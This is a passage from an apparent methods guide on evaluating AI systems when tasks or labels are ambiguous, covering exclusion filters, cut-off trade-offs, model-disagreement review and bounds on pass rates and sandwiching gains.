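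Excluding tasks because raters disagree could also remove the most important ones. In the mental health study, the psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide (an average deviation of 0.60 points on the five-point scales) than about replies on attention disorders (0.46). The deviations also depended on which model wrote the reply. On the scale for making limits clear, they were 0.92 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Grok 4. A cut-off between those figures could keep a prompt in a study of one model but exclude it from a study of the other.

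Selecting items by one group's disagreement is less circular when a different group judges them. *MUCH* (2025), a collection of AI-written answers for testing whether software can spot false claims, kept an answer only if two GPT models agreed on the label of every claim in it. Agreement between two human annotators rose from a kappa of 0.80 before filtering to 0.92 after. The human verdicts played no part in the selection, so this is decent evidence that the filter removed ambiguous answers.

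But the answers the filter removed were also longer, averaging 5.3 claims compared with 4.3 for those it kept. It would remove longer answers more often even if all claims were equally ambiguous. If the models agree on 95% of claims, the filter keeps 86% of answers with three claims and 66% of those with eight.

Filtering on a pre-output score can change the mix of tasks in the same way, even though it doesn't select on the outcome. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench, for example, removed most of the long tasks. Malaviya and colleagues' models labeled 53% of ordinary user queries as needing more context, so a strict filter would discard more than half of them. The study's result would still be valid, but only for the remaining queries.

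Other selection rules can partly undo an ambiguity filter. Khan and colleagues filtered questions for clarity, but they also kept only those that fewer than half of the readers with a time limit answered correctly. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets* found that keeping examples that stronger models get wrong tends to select ones with lower human agreement. A difficulty filter may therefore favour ambiguous tasks that the clarity filter missed.

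### Choosing a cut-off

To choose a cut-off, the researcher needs a pilot in which careful reviewers decide which tasks have more than one reasonable reading. In the table below, 200 of 1,000 pilot tasks are ambiguous. A false positive is a clear task that the cut-off excludes, and a false negative is an ambiguous task that it keeps. The last three columns give the weighted total of both errors, counting each false positive as 1.

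| Exclude tasks that score at least | False positives | False negatives | Total if a false negative costs 1 | Total if it costs 3 | Total if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 140 | **156** | 436 | 1,416 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 160 | **320** | 880 |
| 2 | 280 | 30 | 310 | 370 | **580** |
| No exclusions | 0 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 2,000 |

If keeping an ambiguous task is as bad as discarding a clear one, the researcher should exclude only tasks that score 4 or more. If it is ten times as bad, the cut-off should be 2, even though that discards 280 clear tasks.

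Two published filters trade precision against recall in opposite ways because their purposes differ. Badertdinov and colleagues were building a large set of training tasks and considered precision especially important. They chose the prompt that also shows the model the original fix, which had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of only 0.10. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models contradict themselves when a question is reversed, such as whether Lota in Chile is larger than Buffalo in New York and then whether Buffalo is larger than Lota. An ambiguous question could make a reasonable pair of answers look like a contradiction, while wrongly excluding a clear question only makes the test smaller. Its filter had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.38, so it discarded more clear questions than ambiguous ones.

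A filter with low recall leaves most ambiguous tasks in place. If 38.3% of tasks are underspecified, as in OpenAI's rather unreliable labels, a filter with a recall of 0.10 and a precision of 0.83 would still leave 36% of the remaining tasks underspecified. Badertdinov and colleagues' highest-recall prompt, with a recall of 0.40 and a precision of 0.66, would lower that share to 30% but discard 23% of all tasks. It would be wrong to call the remaining tasks "unambiguous" in either case.

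A second filter helps only if it finds ambiguous tasks that the first one misses. Two filters that each find 40% of the ambiguous tasks would together find 64% if their errors were unrelated, but much less if both miss the same unstated requirements. It would therefore be better to pair a clarity rating with a different kind of check, such as comparing the instruction with the grading criteria or asking readers to write down what the task requires.

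Low recall does less harm when the researcher stratifies the tasks. Suppose the true gain is 18 points on clear tasks and 2 on ambiguous ones, and the researcher sorts tasks with the highest-recall prompt. The measured gains would be about 13 points for the unflagged group and 7 for the flagged group. The difference between groups shrinks from 16 points to about 6, but the overall gain is still correct and no task is lost. Badertdinov and colleagues likewise label their final tasks for problems, such as tests that require a name the task doesn't state, so that users can choose their own subsets.

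### Using disagreement among models to direct review

Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement among models to decide what people should review. Their method is for labelling texts, but it could also work for grading outputs:

1. People label a small random sample and revise the instructions where they prove unclear.
2. Several models label more texts with the revised instructions. The researcher drops any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreement may just reflect poor ability.
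3. People review the texts on which the remaining models disagree and revise the instructions again. They stop when clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements.
4. The models label everything, and people check a random sample for texts that still have more than one defensible label.

*Human-AI Complementarity* directed review similarly, but used a single model's confidence. It accepted the AI's rating when confidence was above a threshold and sent the other items to people.

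Disagreement among models complements a pre-output score. Researchers can use the score to decide which instructions to rewrite, or which tasks need extra evaluators, before generating any outputs. Disagreement among models is only available later, but it can reveal an ambiguity that only a particular output brings out. For example, a rater may not realize that "the summary" could mean a summary of the report, but the models may disagree once they have such a summary to grade.

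However, models that share an interpretation will agree on an ambiguous output, so reviewing only their disagreements would miss it. All four of Rhodes's models agreed on seven labels that were probably wrong. The last step includes a random sample to estimate how many such cases remain.

### Bounding a conclusion when some labels are unsettled

Nakamura and colleagues don't force a label onto the texts that remain ambiguous. They calculate the result twice, once with every ambiguous label set to 0 and once with every one set to 1. For $N$ outputs, let $\hat Y_i$ be 1 if output $i$ passes and let $A_i$ be 1 if its verdict is unsettled. The true pass rate $\theta$ then lies in the range

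$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\hat Y_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[(1-A_i)\hat Y_i + A_i\right]$$

This assumes that the verdicts on all the other outputs are correct, an assumption that the paper's appendix relaxes.

Nobody has to review every output. Let $\hat A_i$ be 1 if the models disagree about output $i$, let $S_i$ be 1 if it is in the random sample that people check, and let $\pi$ be the chance of being in that sample. The formula then uses

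$$\tilde A_i = \hat A_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi}(A_i - \hat A_i)$$

in place of $A_i$. For example, suppose the models disagree on 150 of 1,000 outputs, and people check a random 100. They find five outputs that the models disagreed on but that have a settled verdict, and three that the models agreed on but that are ambiguous. Each checked output represents ten, so the estimated number of ambiguous outputs is $150 - 50 + 30 = 130$.

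Of the 850 outputs that the models agreed on, 600 passed. If three of the five settled outputs and two of the three ambiguous ones also passed, the estimated number of settled passes is $600 + 30 - 20 = 610$. The pass rate is therefore between 61% and 74%. A rival system with a pass rate of 80% is better whatever anyone decides about the ambiguous outputs, but one with 70% may not be. (These limits are estimates, so they also have sampling error.)

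Nakamura and colleagues recommend calling a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label. Calling too many texts ambiguous makes the range unnecessarily wide, while calling too few ambiguous can make it so narrow that it excludes the true value.

The method was applied to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. A review of 200 of the roughly 4,500 passages classed 24 (12%) as ambiguous. Even at that rate, different defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. The ordinary analyses gave much more precise results, but only because they assumed that every passage had one correct label.

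The same idea applies to a sandwiching gain. Suppose a share $u$ of evaluators pass an output without help and a share $v$ pass it with help. The gain is $v - u$ if "pass" is correct and $u - v$ if "fail" is correct. If the correct verdict is unsettled, the output contributes between $-|v-u|$ and $+|v-u|$.

In the 100-task study, the tasks with low and medium ambiguity contribute 13.6 points to the overall gain. If none of the 20 high-ambiguity tasks has a settled verdict, and assistance changes the share of judges who pass each output by 10 points on average, those tasks contribute between −2 and +2 points. The overall gain is then between 11.6 and 15.6 points, so assistance helps whichever readings of those tasks are right.

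### What a study should report

A reader needs enough information to tell whether the handling of ambiguous tasks affected the result:

- **The score:** the question that raters answered, who they were, what they could see, how well they agreed and how the researcher combined their ratings.
- **Its timing:** whether the ratings came before any outputs, and whether anyone involved already knew which tasks had caused trouble.
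- **The cut-off:** its value, when the researcher chose it, and its estimated false positives and false negatives.
- **The exclusions:** how many tasks the rule removed, and how they differed from the others in length, subject and difficulty.
- **The results:** the main outcome with and without the excluded tasks, and separately for each ambiguity level.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a good example of how to report exclusions. It removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts disagreed about who was responsible or to blame. It then compared the full and reduced sets of questions, which had a similar broad composition but different answer frequencies.

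Reporting results with the excluded tasks means running them too. If that costs too much, the researcher can run a random sample of them and give those tasks extra weight. The report on the 100-task study might read: "Three raters scored every instruction for ambiguity before any model attempted the task. The analysis plan set the cut-off at 4, which excluded 20 tasks, 14 of them long. The gain was 17 points without the excluded tasks and 14 points with them."
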